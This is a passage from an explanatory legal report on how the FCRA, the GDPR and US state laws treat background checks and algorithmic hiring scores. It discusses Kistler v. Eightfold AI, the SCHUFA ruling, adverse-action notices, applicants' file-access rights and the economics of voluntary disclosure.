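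The two rulings are closer than they look. A disclaimer is decent evidence of a company's purpose if the company enforces it, but poor evidence if the rest of the website encourages people to check up on tenants and employees. The bookkeeper's rights therefore depend on the site's marketing and its dealings with other customers, which she probably knows nothing about. People-search reports were also the least accurate product in Lageson and Stewart's New Jersey study.

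### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

On 20 January 2026, two Californians, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI in a state court in Contra Costa County on behalf of everyone in their position. Eightfold sells recruitment software to more than 100 large employers, including Microsoft, Morgan Stanley and Starbucks. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs' lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. But the plaintiffs claim that Eightfold has been producing consumer reports without following the FCRA or its Californian counterpart, which does not require them to show discrimination.

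Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through web pages with "eightfold.ai/careers" in their address. She got no interview. According to the complaint, nobody gave her a separate notice that a report would be obtained, and she received neither a copy of the report nor a chance to correct it.

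The product at issue is the Match Score, which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. In their complaint, the plaintiffs infer how it works from Eightfold's patent, its marketing and a post by one of its engineers. A language model first compares the CV with the job description. It can detect, for example, that a machine-learning engineer at a financial technology firm and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work. The software then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, how well the applicant's seniority fits, how closely their past employers resemble the hiring company, how likely they are to join a company like it, and how they compare with the hiring manager and with high performers in the job. Finally, it combines these features into a score, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs whose outcomes Eightfold knows. The plaintiffs allege that employers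 typically review only the highly ranked candidates.

A lot depends on where the data come from, and the complaint runs together several sources that raise different legal problems.

Some of the data is what the applicant typed in or uploaded. Nobody disputes that Eightfold analyses it.

The plaintiffs say some of it is information about the applicant that Eightfold found elsewhere. They say its privacy policy names LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow as sources for candidate profiles. If they can prove that Eightfold used such data on people like Kistler, it was doing much the same thing as a traditional screening firm. Their allegations about location data, internet activity and tracking cookies are more striking but weaker. The plaintiffs make them "upon information and belief", the usual formula when they have no direct proof, and a privacy policy that lists everything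 a company may collect does not establish what went into a score.

The rest is data about other people. Eightfold advertises a model trained on more than 1.5 billion data points. The complaint also alleges that Eightfold keeps applicants' data after they apply and may use it to assess other people, or the same person for another job. If so, something Kistler told Microsoft could affect how PayPal later assesses her.

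Eightfold denies the allegations. In a statement quoted by Epstein Becker Green, it said its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". This contradicts the claim that Eightfold scrapes information about applicants, but it doesn't rule out training a model on what customers have supplied about thousands of other people.

Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for the Northern District of California, on 2 March according to the training company AI CERTs. In April it asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that the FCRA does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In its July reply brief, quoted in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold called the Act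 "a lasting solution — just to a different problem" and denied that it compiles dossiers from third-party sources or sells reports. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard both sides on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case roughly a month later, and no ruling seems to have followed.

### Software maker or reporting agency

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. Eightfold therefore cannot win the motion just by denying that it gathers outside data. It needs a legal argument that would hold even if the plaintiffs' description of the product were correct.

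Eightfold's best argument is that the employer does the evaluating and Eightfold only makes the tool. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, an opinion piece, compares the company to a seller of database software, which does not become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data. The comparison is weak because a database only returns what somebody put into it. A Match Score is a new judgement about the applicant, and the Act covers evaluating information as well as assembling it.

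*Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae* (2019) is a stronger precedent, decided by the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers. The case concerned software that Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, licensed to lenders. The software analysed a borrower's credit reports and indicated whether Fannie Mae could buy the loan. It had mistaken one couple's earlier short sale for a foreclosure, and they had trouble refinancing. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. It reasoned that the lender did the assembling and evaluating, because the lender used the tool, and that Fannie Mae's purpose was to help lenders work out which loans it would buy, not to supply reports on consumers.

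The first half of that reasoning helps Eightfold a great deal, because Fannie Mae's software also produced an evaluation. The second half helps it less, because Eightfold does not buy mortgages, and employers pay it to tell them about applicants. The source of the information also matters. Lenders ordered the credit reports themselves in the Fannie Mae case, while the plaintiffs say that Eightfold supplies its own data.

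The other precedent is *Sweet v. LinkedIn*, a 2015 case from the same federal district about a feature called Reference Searches. Mintz's *California District Court Holds LinkedIn's Reference Searches* (2015) gives an example. Tom, who works in human resources, is considering an applicant called Matt. His search shows that Matt used to work at DEF Corp. and suggests Lizzy as a reference, because she is in Tom's network and her profile shows that she worked there at the same time. The plaintiffs had all used LinkedIn to apply or interview for jobs, and they argued that such results were consumer reports.

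Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal dismissed their claims. His *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015) lists several provisions of the FCRA that apply only when a consumer reporting agency supplies a consumer report, and he found neither an agency nor a report. The employment histories came from the applicants, so he treated them as information about LinkedIn's own transactions with them. He also reasoned that LinkedIn had gathered the histories to help its members share information, not to report on them. In his view, a list of former colleagues did not bear on anyone's character or mode of living, and it helped an employer find people to ask but was not itself a factor in the hiring decision.

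This is a generous reading of the exclusion. If typing a CV into a website is a "transaction" with the site, any company can avoid the Act by getting people to enter their own details. National Law Review expects the exclusion to come up in Kistler too. ZwillGen, a law firm, makes the related point that applicants who supply most of the inputs could be said to control what the algorithm screens. That control is limited, though, because Kistler could decide what to put in her CV but had no influence over how it would look against tens of millions of other people's careers.

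Sweet would give Eightfold only limited protection. The exclusion applies only if the information comes solely from dealings with the applicant, so a single item from GitHub would make it unavailable. A Match Score also differs from a list of names because it expresses a view of the applicant and, according to the complaint, employers use it to decide whom to consider. Fox Rothschild suggests that the case for treating an AI tool's output as a consumer report grows stronger as the tool moves from organising facts to drawing inferences. Judges will probably agree, although the Act does not make this distinction and plainly covers a report that only states a conviction.

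Eightfold could also argue that its score is not a stand-alone rating of a candidate and only measures the match with a particular job, as a company document quoted in the complaint says. But every report on an applicant serves a particular decision. A tenant risk score measures the fit between a person and a lease, and the screening firm that sells it is generally accepted to be a consumer reporting agency.

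Fox Rothschild advises vendors to consider whether they could fall within a legal exception, for instance by acting as the employer's agent. But that role may expose them to discrimination claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, another California case about hiring software, the court has let such claims proceed on the theory that the vendor was the employers' agent.

The plaintiffs can also sue under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975. Under the FCRA, an "investigative" report contains information about character and reputation gathered by interviewing people who know the applicant. The Californian statute uses a similar term but covers such information obtained "through any means", which could easily include software. Its minimum damages are also far higher than the FCRA's.

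### What the withdrawn guidance changes

For about seven months, starting in October 2024, the CFPB had an official answer to the question in Kistler. In Circular 2024-06, it told the agencies that enforce the FCRA that employers had to follow the Act when they used dossiers or algorithmic scores bought from other companies to judge workers.

The complaint quotes two passages from the circular that fit Eightfold closely. The first says that a company could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collects data to train an algorithm that scores workers. The second says the same of a developer who generates scores with data from anyone except the employer receiving the report, such as public sources or the developer's other customers. Under the circular, then, training on data about other employers' applicants could be enough to count as assembling or evaluating, and it would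 hardly matter whether Eightfold had looked Kistler up on LinkedIn.

The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, in the same notice that withdrew its opinions on background checks. It cited its general policy of issuing less guidance, and also said that some of the documents had adopted interpretations inconsistent with the statutes and had burdened companies without the public consultation that a binding rule requires. It did not identify those documents, and it did not say that an algorithmic score is not a consumer report.

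In the same month, the CFPB dropped a rule on data brokers that it had proposed in December 2024. Under the rule, a company that sold information about people's income, credit history, credit score or debt payments would have been a consumer reporting agency, whatever its customers did with the data. Brokers would also have found it harder to rely on disclaimers, because the rule would have covered information that a broker should have expected somebody to use for a purpose in the Act. The CFPB said a rule was not necessary or appropriate at that time.

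The data-broker rule would have created obligations that courts could enforce, and its withdrawal leaves people-search sites subject to conflicting case law. The circular never bound courts, so its withdrawal doesn't change the statute Judge Gonzalez Rogers has to interpret, and she may or may not find the CFPB's old reasoning persuasive. But applicants clearly lost a regulator that intended to act on that reasoning.

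The circular's withdrawal may also have made it harder for applicants to win damages. People who cannot prove actual harm, financial or emotional, can claim damages only for wilful violations. The Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company which misreads the FCRA does not break it wilfully if its reading was objectively reasonable, and the lack of guidance from courts and regulators counted in the company's favour. While the circular stood, a vendor would have struggled to argue that a contradictory reading was reasonable. Kistler applied to PayPal in December 2025, seven months after the circular was withdrawn. Even if the court decides that Match Scores are consumer reports, Eightfold can argue that this was uncertain when she applied.

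### The European test

The GDPR's general duties apply to data about an identifiable person, including the bookkeeper's ranking, so it would matter little whether the ranking was a "report". The hospital's in-house model, which the FCRA doesn't cover at all, has to meet the same GDPR requirements. So does a people-search site that covers people in Europe, regardless of its terms of use.

The disputed boundary is that of Article 22, which adds a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

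For years, scoring companies and their customers seemed able to avoid the law on automated decisions easily. A scoring company could say that it only produced a number and that its customer made the decision, and the customer could say that one of its employees had looked at the number. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed this loophole on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21.

The case began when a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held about them and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and outlined its methods in general terms, but would not reveal how it weighted the data and said that lenders made the decisions. The data-protection authority in Hesse declined to take further action, so the applicant went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the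 question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Court found that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. It was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender had made a decision. The applicant would then have to ask the lender for an explanation it did not have, while SCHUFA, which held the information, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22.

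The same reasoning should apply to hiring, since an employment contract is also a contract. Suppose the hospital interviews nearly everyone with a score of 4 or more and almost nobody below it. The vendor's score then looks like the decision, even if a recruiter signs off on each outcome. The judgment does not specify how much weight is enough when a recruiter rejects, say, 60% of people with low scores. That depends on evidence of how the employer usually acts on scores, which an individual applicant will rarely have.

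The argument about software also arises in Europe, but its outcome matters less there. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, who determines why and how to use data, from a processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. SCHUFA ran its scoring as a controller. A vendor that only runs software on the hospital's instructions may be a processor, but then the hospital is the controller and is responsible for both the score and the decision. In America, if Eightfold is not an agency and PayPal is only its customer, the FCRA gives the applicant nobody to hold responsible for the score.

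In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The new wording would replace the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The three exceptions would stay, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This last change matters most for hiring, because employers relying on the contract exception would no longer have to explain why they could not have had someone read the applications. Supporters thought the rewrite clarified a badly drafted article, while critics objected that it turned a prohibition into a permission. A later draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped the rewrite. The Commission's version needs the approval of both the Council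 and the European Parliament to become law. Until they agree on a change, the 2016 text and the SCHUFA judgment apply.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no *meaningful* human involvement. When judging this, an organisation must consider how far the decision came from profiling. Such decisions are generally lawful so long as people are told about them, can contest them and can get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, a category that does not include criminal convictions. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, so a British vendor has more room than a German one to argue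 that its customer made the decision.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, replaced a more demanding AI law that had never taken effect. It covers automated decision-making technology that organisations use to "materially influence" consequential decisions such as hiring. It mainly requires notice and disclosure, and gives people further rights after a refusal. What counts as material influence will depend partly on the state's rules, which were still in draft when Epstein Becker Green wrote. xAI, which sued over the old law, may also challenge the new one.

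California's regulations, which its privacy agency completed in 2025, are narrower. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about jobs, housing, lending and a few other matters. Human involvement takes a decision out of the rules, but only if it is real. The person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the result. (The state's anti-discrimination rules are wider and reach systems that merely "facilitate" an employment decision.)

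These tests can give different results for the same software. Suppose 200 people apply to the hospital and the software ranks them. If a recruiter opens only the top 20 applications, the other 180 people are rejected on the ranking alone, and their rejections probably meet all the tests. Now suppose the recruiter reads all 200 applications with the score beside each name, often disagrees with the scores, but gives people with high scores the benefit of the doubt. Colorado's law could well apply, because the scores have affected who gets through. Article 22 probably does not, since it is hard to say that the recruiter draws strongly on the scores. California's rules do not apply either, provided the recruiter understands the scores and is free to depart from them.

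Both states' rules also have to accommodate the FCRA. California's privacy statute exempts the handling of information for consumer reports to the extent that the FCRA regulates it. The exemption covers the consumer reporting agency, the companies that supply it with data and the user of the report. The statute also applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so the ADMT rules made under it do not apply to the hospital if it is a charity. In Colorado's case, the FCRA generally lets states add protections but reserves some subjects for federal law, including the notice that a user must give after taking adverse action because of a consumer report. A company could therefore object to a Colorado notice requirement that covers the same subject.

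The outcome of Kistler therefore affects which rules apply to Match Scores in California. If the scores are consumer reports, the FCRA applies and mostly overrides the state's ADMT rules. If they are not, the ADMT rules can apply, but only where the score has replaced human decision-making. Neither would cover a score from a vendor that is not a consumer reporting agency if a recruiter weighs it properly.

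The table applies each test to the four cases. The entries for Colorado and California describe the position from January 2027.

| | FCRA | GDPR, Article 22 | UK rules | Colorado SB 26-189 | California ADMT rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal check bought from a third party | Applies | Applies only if the result in effect decides the matter; Article 10 rules out most such checks anyway | Apply only without meaningful human involvement | Probably applies only if the report includes a score or recommendation that materially influences the decision | Exempt as far as the FCRA governs the check |
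| Employer's in-house model | Does not apply to the score, only to any consumer report fed into it | Applies if the model in effect decides | Apply without meaningful human involvement | Applies if the model materially influences the decision | Apply if the model replaces human decision-making |
| People-search site that disclaims FCRA use | Disputed: compare *Kidd* and *Finlay* | Rarely applies, since a person usually reads the report; the rest of the GDPR does | Rarely apply, for the same reason | Probably does not apply to a plain list of records | Probably do not apply if a person weighs the report |
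| Vendor's score built partly on outside data | Undecided: *Kistler* | Applies if the user draws strongly on the score | Depends on the user's involvement; courts need not follow SCHUFA | Applies if the score materially influences the decision | Apply if the score replaces human decision-making, unless the FCRA governs it |

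## Telling the applicant before the check and before the refusal

The bookkeeper needs to learn of a stranger's conviction in her report while the hospital job is still open so that she can contest it. The FCRA therefore requires an employer to notify her before it orders a consumer report and again before it rejects her based on that report. People applying for homes and loans usually hear nothing until after the decision.

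### The sequence for a job

Section 604(b) of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, governs everything up to the refusal. Section 615 governs the refusal itself. Together they produce this order of events:

1. Certification. The hospital certifies to the screening firm that it has made the disclosure and obtained the permission described next, that it will send the applicant a copy before acting against her, and that it will not use the report to break equal-opportunity law.
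2. Disclosure. The hospital tells her in writing that it may obtain a consumer report for employment purposes. The document must consist "solely of the disclosure".
3. Permission. She authorises the report in writing, and may do so on the same document.
4. The report. The screening firm sends it to the hospital. The firm may also have to tell her that it is passing on public records, under the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes*.
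5. The copy. If the hospital intends to reject her even partly because of the report, it must first send her a copy and a summary of her rights. Lawyers call this the pre-adverse action notice.
6. The wait. The Act does not give a length.
7. The final notice. The hospital tells her of the refusal and identifies the screening firm. It adds that the firm did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and that she has 60 days to request a free copy and may dispute errors. If a credit score played a part, she gets the score too.

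Certification comes first here because the screening firm may not release a report without it, but it is worded as if the disclosure and permission have already happened. None of the seven steps requires the hospital to give its reasons.

Courts have read "solely" strictly. In a 2020 case against the retailer Fred Meyer, the federal appeals court for the western states held that an employer cannot put disclosures required by state law in the same document as the federal one, according to the *FCRA Class Action Review* (2025). The *Review* criticizes lawyers for now bringing class actions against "well-meaning employers" over such combined forms. An extra paragraph may well distract an applicant, but getting a copy of the report too late harms her far more.

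The Act is vague about how long an employer must wait between the two notices. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips tells its clients to wait "a reasonable period." *Timing Between Sending Pre-Adverse and Final Adverse Action Notices*, from the screening company Certiphi, recommends at least five business days, based on FTC guidance and a few court cases. An employer that promises a specific period may have to keep to it. *Federal District Court Holds Employer to its Promise* (Fliegel, Mora and Shah) describes a Wisconsin case in which the notice promised five days and the employer allowed three, which the court considered a potential violation. Even five days gives an applicant time to object but rarely enough to get a correction, since the screening firm normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

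Truck drivers can get less protection than other applicants. If a driver has applied for a regulated transport job and dealt with the employer only by post, telephone or computer, the employer may obtain consent to the check orally. It may also refuse the driver first and notify them up to three business days later.

### Homes and loans

Section 604(b) applies only to employment. A screening firm may send a report to a lender considering an application, or to a landlord with a legitimate business need in a transaction the applicant started. Under the federal Act, neither the lender nor the landlord needs the applicant's written permission or has to show her the report before refusing.

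Under section 615, a landlord who refuses an applicant because of a report must tell her and name the screening firm. According to the FTC, lenders have an additional duty to send a "risk-based pricing" notice when they approve a loan on less favourable terms because of a consumer report. The lender can send this notice with the approval, so a borrower may not learn that her report raised her interest rate until she gets the loan.

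A landlord would reasonably object to a long delay. An empty flat that rents for $1,500 a month means about $350 in lost rent each week, and other applicants may be ready to move in. But if the landlord doesn't wait, an applicant who finds an error in the report can benefit from correcting it only in her next application, for which she may have to pay another fee.

### Refusals that come before the notice

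On 20 November 2026 a job applicant sued TaskUs, an outsourcing company, in a federal court in Texas. *Worker sues TaskUs over alleged eight-minute background check axe* (Romero, 2026) gives the timetable alleged in the complaint. TaskUs offered him a job on 1 September and was sent a report by the screening firm First Advantage on 5 September. At 3:43 p.m. on 7 September, First Advantage sent him a pre-adverse action notice, and at 3:51 a TaskUs coordinator withdrew the offer. Seven minutes later he replied that he was ready to discuss the report and his rehabilitation. The coordinator answered that management had reviewed the report the previous week and decided he did not meet the criteria.

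The coordinator's answer is more damaging than the eight minutes that made the headline. If managers had made their final decision before the notice went out, a longer wait would not have helped, because nobody was still open to persuasion. The formal refusal followed on 12 September, so a file containing only the two official notices would show a gap of five days, or four business days, since 7 September was Labor Day. The complaint calls the formal refusal, and an 8 September reminder about the first notice, "sham notices". It also alleges that TaskUs certified to First Advantage that it would follow the procedure but had no policy of doing so. No court has ruled on these claims.

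The man wanted to explain his record and does not seem to have disputed it. Appeals courts differ on whether the Act protects a chance to explain. In the Fred Meyer case, the court held that applicants get a copy of the report so that they can dispute errors with the screening firm, and that the employer does not have to discuss it with them. In *Robertson v. Allied Solutions* (2018), the appeals court in Chicago recognised that a person may also want to put an accurate but unflattering entry in context. This broader reading better explains why the notice comes from the employer, since a screening firm can correct a conviction but cannot decide to overlook it.

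Other employers have also got the order wrong. Littler, another employers' law firm, describes an applicant whose pre-adverse notice said that the company had already "decided to revoke" his offer. The company had based its decision on a criminal record that was not his, and he had told it so. The human-resources association SHRM describes a case in which the employer never sent the final report. The judge wrote that the Act entitles applicants to a "real opportunity" to contest a report before the employer relies on it.

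### When the grade arrives with the report

An employer can outsource so much of its screening that it has little left to decide. In *Goode v. LexisNexis Risk & Information Analytics Group, Inc*, the federal judge DuBois (2012) considered such a system, called Esteem. Retailers paid to use it and contributed reports of theft by their own staff when they had referred the case for prosecution or the employee had signed an admission. When a retailer asked about an applicant, LexisNexis searched these reports and graded any match by rules agreed with that retailer. It labelled applicants who fell below a threshold "noncompetitive".

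LexisNexis sent the report to the retailer and then wrote to the applicant on the retailer's letterhead, enclosing a copy. Several days later it sent the final refusal on the same letterhead. The first letter stated that LexisNexis "did not participate in any employment decision".

Keesha Goode received one of these letters in 2009 after applying to a Family Dollar shop. A previous employer had reported her for theft. She wrote to LexisNexis that she had been accused of failing to report a colleague, not of theft, and that she had stolen nothing. LexisNexis replied that the report was accurate, and Family Dollar may never have known that she disputed it. The second plaintiff, Victoria Goodman, was a cashier at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which checked her background because she applied for a promotion. Rite Aid fired her on 30 November 2009, two days before LexisNexis sent the first letter.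 She got her job back through a union grievance.

DuBois held that, on the plaintiffs' account, the grade itself was the adverse action, so LexisNexis should have sent the copy before issuing it. LexisNexis had argued that adverse action occurs when the employer rejects someone. But the Act's definition includes "any other decision for employment purposes" that adversely affects an applicant, and the plaintiffs alleged that no one at the retailers reviewed the grades. DuBois also held that a screening firm can be liable for not sending the copy first, because the duty falls on any "person" who intends to take adverse action.

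LexisNexis relied mainly on *Obabueki v. IBM* (2001). IBM's staff decided at a meeting to withdraw a job offer, sent the applicant his report two days later, considered his explanation, and formally withdrew the offer five days after that. The court held that the internal decision was not yet an adverse action. DuBois accepted that result because IBM could still have changed its mind. In another case, Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage company, had labelled a loan application "caution", but an independent lender decided what to do about it. The retailers using Esteem allegedly made no such independent decision.

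The ruling decided only a motion to dismiss, and DuBois called part of it "a close case". It also leaves employers an easy way around it, since a manager who glances at each grade and never overrules one makes the system look more like IBM's. Something like this may already be happening. Asurint's *Recent Lawsuit Spotlights Adverse Action and Adjudication Practices* describes a later complaint, which alleges that a retailer's staff treated the label "Review in Progress" as ineligible and looked no further, while the screening firm generated the letter automatically. The European SCHUFA ruling is harder to avoid this way, because its test is how strongly the user relies on the score.

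Section 615 requires the final notice to say that the screening firm did not make the decision, which can be untrue in such cases. Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures* cites an FTC opinion from 2000 that employers should leave this statement out when it is untrue. The opinion answered a screening firm whose customers wanted the firm's view on whether to hire each applicant. An employer that copies the standard wording anyway tells the applicant that the firm knows nothing about the reasons for the refusal, even though the firm may have applied the threshold that excluded her.

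### What European firms must tell people

Under the GDPR, the duty to inform people starts when a firm collects data about them. Article 13 covers data collected from the person. When the bookkeeper fills in the hospital's form, the hospital would have to tell her why it wants the data, its legal ground for using them, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and what rights she has. If it plans a solely automated decision of the kind Article 22 covers, it must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

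Article 14 covers data that a firm gets from another source, such as a former employer or a public register. The firm must give the person much the same information, and also say what types of data it holds and where they came from. It must do this within a month, or sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data on before then. A screening firm that acquired a record about the bookkeeper in March and reported it to the hospital in June should have written to her in April at the latest. In the United States, such a firm can keep a file on her for years without telling her.

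The duty to inform people has exceptions, including one for cases where informing them would take disproportionate effort. Bisnode, a business-information company, tried to rely on this exception in Poland. It had copied details of several million sole traders from public registers and emailed only the 90,000 or so whose addresses it had, because posting letters to the others would have cost too much. The Polish data-protection authority fined it about €220,000 in 2019. A court later overturned the fine and the part of the decision about people who had stopped trading, but agreed that Bisnode should have told the rest. More than 12,000 of those who got the email, about 13%, objected to Bisnode's use of their data.

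Under the GDPR, consent is a valid ground for a check only if the applicant gives it freely and can refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. The European data-protection authorities said in joint guidance in 2020 that workers can rarely refuse an employer freely, and an applicant who needs the job is in much the same position. European employers usually rely on another ground, such as a legal duty to check, or a legitimate interest that they must weigh against the applicant's interests. In America the hospital must have the bookkeeper's signed consent, but section 604(b) doesn't stop it from rejecting her if she refuses.

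### Why an optional check is hard to refuse

Even if the law forbade the hospital to insist, so that applicants could really choose, very little might change. Two economists, Grossman and Milgrom, showed why in separate 1981 papers about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Economists call the process unravelling, and it is the same one that leads Stiglitz's able workers to supply proof of their ability.

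Imagine three equally large groups of applicants. If the hospital knew their records, it would pay $60,000 to those with a clean record, $50,000 to those with a minor old conviction and $40,000 to those with a recent theft conviction. It pays each applicant who refuses a check the average of these amounts across everyone who refuses.

| Who agrees to a check | Pay for those who refuse | Who would now gain by agreeing |
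|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $50,000 | Clean records, who would get $60,000 |
| Clean records | $45,000 | Minor convictions, who would get $50,000 |
| Clean records and minor convictions | $40,000 | Nobody |

By the end, the hospital can correctly assume that everyone who refuses has a theft conviction. The people in the middle group would have preferred that nobody agreed to a check, since they earn $50,000 either way and have now had to reveal a conviction. But they could not stop the applicants with clean records from agreeing first.

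In *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) applied this to personal data. He pointed to firms that reward people for volunteering information, such as insurers that offer discounts to drivers who let their driving be monitored. Privacy law often tries to give people control over their own data, but Peppet objected that control cannot prevent unravelling, because people with favourable information will use that control to disclose it. This makes the European doubts about consent look well founded, and even a little too narrow, since refusing can hurt an applicant without any pressure from the employer.

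Unravelling can stop early or fail to start, however. Agreeing to a check may have a cost. Suppose the time, the loss of privacy and the risk of somebody else's conviction appearing in the report are together worth $6,000 to an applicant. Those with clean records still agree at first, since $54,000 beats $50,000. The middle group would then get $44,000 after this cost by agreeing and $45,000 by refusing, so they refuse. (If the hospital already assumed the worst about everyone who refused, they would agree after all, so either outcome can last.)

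Some people with clean records may also refuse on principle. If half of them do, and everyone in the middle group agrees, the average value of those who refuse rises from $40,000 to about $46,700. That helps people with theft convictions a lot, but it still gives the middle group no reason to refuse, because they get $50,000 by agreeing.

Another condition is that applicants benefit from showing a clean record. If the job has a fixed salary of $44,000 and the hospital has more vacancies than applicants, it will hire unchecked applicants, because they are worth $50,000 on average. If fifty people apply for one vacancy, a clean record helps an applicant stand out, so applicants are again under pressure to agree to a check. Applicants must also know what a check will show, but the bookkeeper may agree to one because she doesn't know that a stranger's conviction is in her file.

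Finally, employers have to draw the right conclusion from a refusal. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another guessed it. The guessers overestimated the hidden numbers, so players with low numbers often gained by staying silent. Feedback made the guessers more sceptical, though, and a hospital that hires hundreds of people a year gets more practice than most participants in experiments. A law could prevent unravelling more reliably by forbidding the hospital to use the information.

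### Whether applicants read notices, and the case against requiring more

There is little direct evidence on whether job applicants read or understand FCRA disclosures, but studies of online terms suggest that many may not. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers on 90 software companies' websites opened the licence agreement. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020) asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Almost three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses allowing the site to share their data with employers and take their first-born child as payment.

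People probably pay attention to a notice when they can still do something about it. A one-page disclosure should hold their attention better than a long contract, but an applicant who reads it can only sign or give up the job. The pre-adverse action notice gives the applicant more to act on, because it comes with the report itself and, if the employer follows the law, before a final decision. The man suing TaskUs replied to the withdrawal of his offer within seven minutes.

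California's *SB 7*, a 2025 bill, would have required employers to tell applicants if they planned to use an automated decision system in filling the position. The bookkeeper would then have learned about the ranking software whether or not its output was a consumer report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses "using even the most innocuous tools" and said the bill did not directly address misuse. In *Veto Request*, state senator Choi (2025) had complained that it covered low-risk systems and decisions in which people were involved. Industry groups estimated that the bill would cost employers more than $1 billion, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, but that figure was for the whole bill, which also restricted how employers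 could use the systems.

The objection has some force, because if nearly every employer uses such software, nearly every advertisement will carry the same sentence, and an applicant will learn nothing that helps her choose between them. But this is as much a reason to improve the notices as to require fewer of them. She could act on a notice that listed the software, the sources of its data and how to ask for a human reviewer. *SB 947* (2026), by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, quotes a passage about dismissal and discipline in which Newsom also wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy regulations worked. Those regulations do require a notice before use, as do Colorado's new law and New York City's rule on hiring software, but each covers only certain businesses and systems.

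The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again in 2026 with SB 947. The new bill dropped the advance notice because of the veto, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), and no longer covered job applicants. Employers still objected that they would have to send a notice whenever the software assisted with a decision, even slightly. Legislators later limited the duty to decisions that rest primarily on an automated system. On 30 September, Newsom signed the bill, one of several laws covered in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), California employers will have to notify employees whom they discipline or dismiss primarily on the basis of an automated system from July 2027; the law does not require them to notify applicants they reject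 the same way.

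## Getting the file and an explanation of the score

After the hospital turns her down, the bookkeeper can ask the screening firm for a free copy of her file. The copy should show her the stranger's conviction, but not how much it counted against her. If a model scored her, American law mostly lets the firm withhold the score. Lenders have to give reasons for a refusal, but employers and landlords do not. European law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, which the EU's highest court interpreted in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

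### What the FCRA lets a person see

Section 609 of the FCRA, *Disclosures to consumers*, requires a consumer reporting agency to give people "all information" in their file when they ask. The agency must also name its sources and everyone who obtained a report on the person in the past two years for employment or the past year for other purposes. The bookkeeper could find out with a single request which employers had checked her, including any that never told her. Unless she sues, the agency doesn't have to name people it interviewed solely for an investigative report on her character.

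She does not have to wait for a refusal before requesting her file. The big credit bureaus, and nationwide agencies that specialise in tenant or employment histories, must give anyone who asks a free copy of their file once a year. But she has to know which firms to ask, and she may never have heard of the one whose file contains the mistaken conviction.

Firms have also disputed what belongs in the file. In *Cortez*, the case about the mistaken sanctions alert, TransUnion left the alert out of the copy it gave the consumer and argued that another company stored the data. The appeals court held that the alert was still part of her file. In a 2024 opinion on file disclosure, the CFPB told agencies to name the vendor that sold them a record as well as the court that created it. The vendor's name matters because correcting the court's record does not correct the vendor's copy. According to LexBlog,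 the CFPB withdrew the opinion in 2025.

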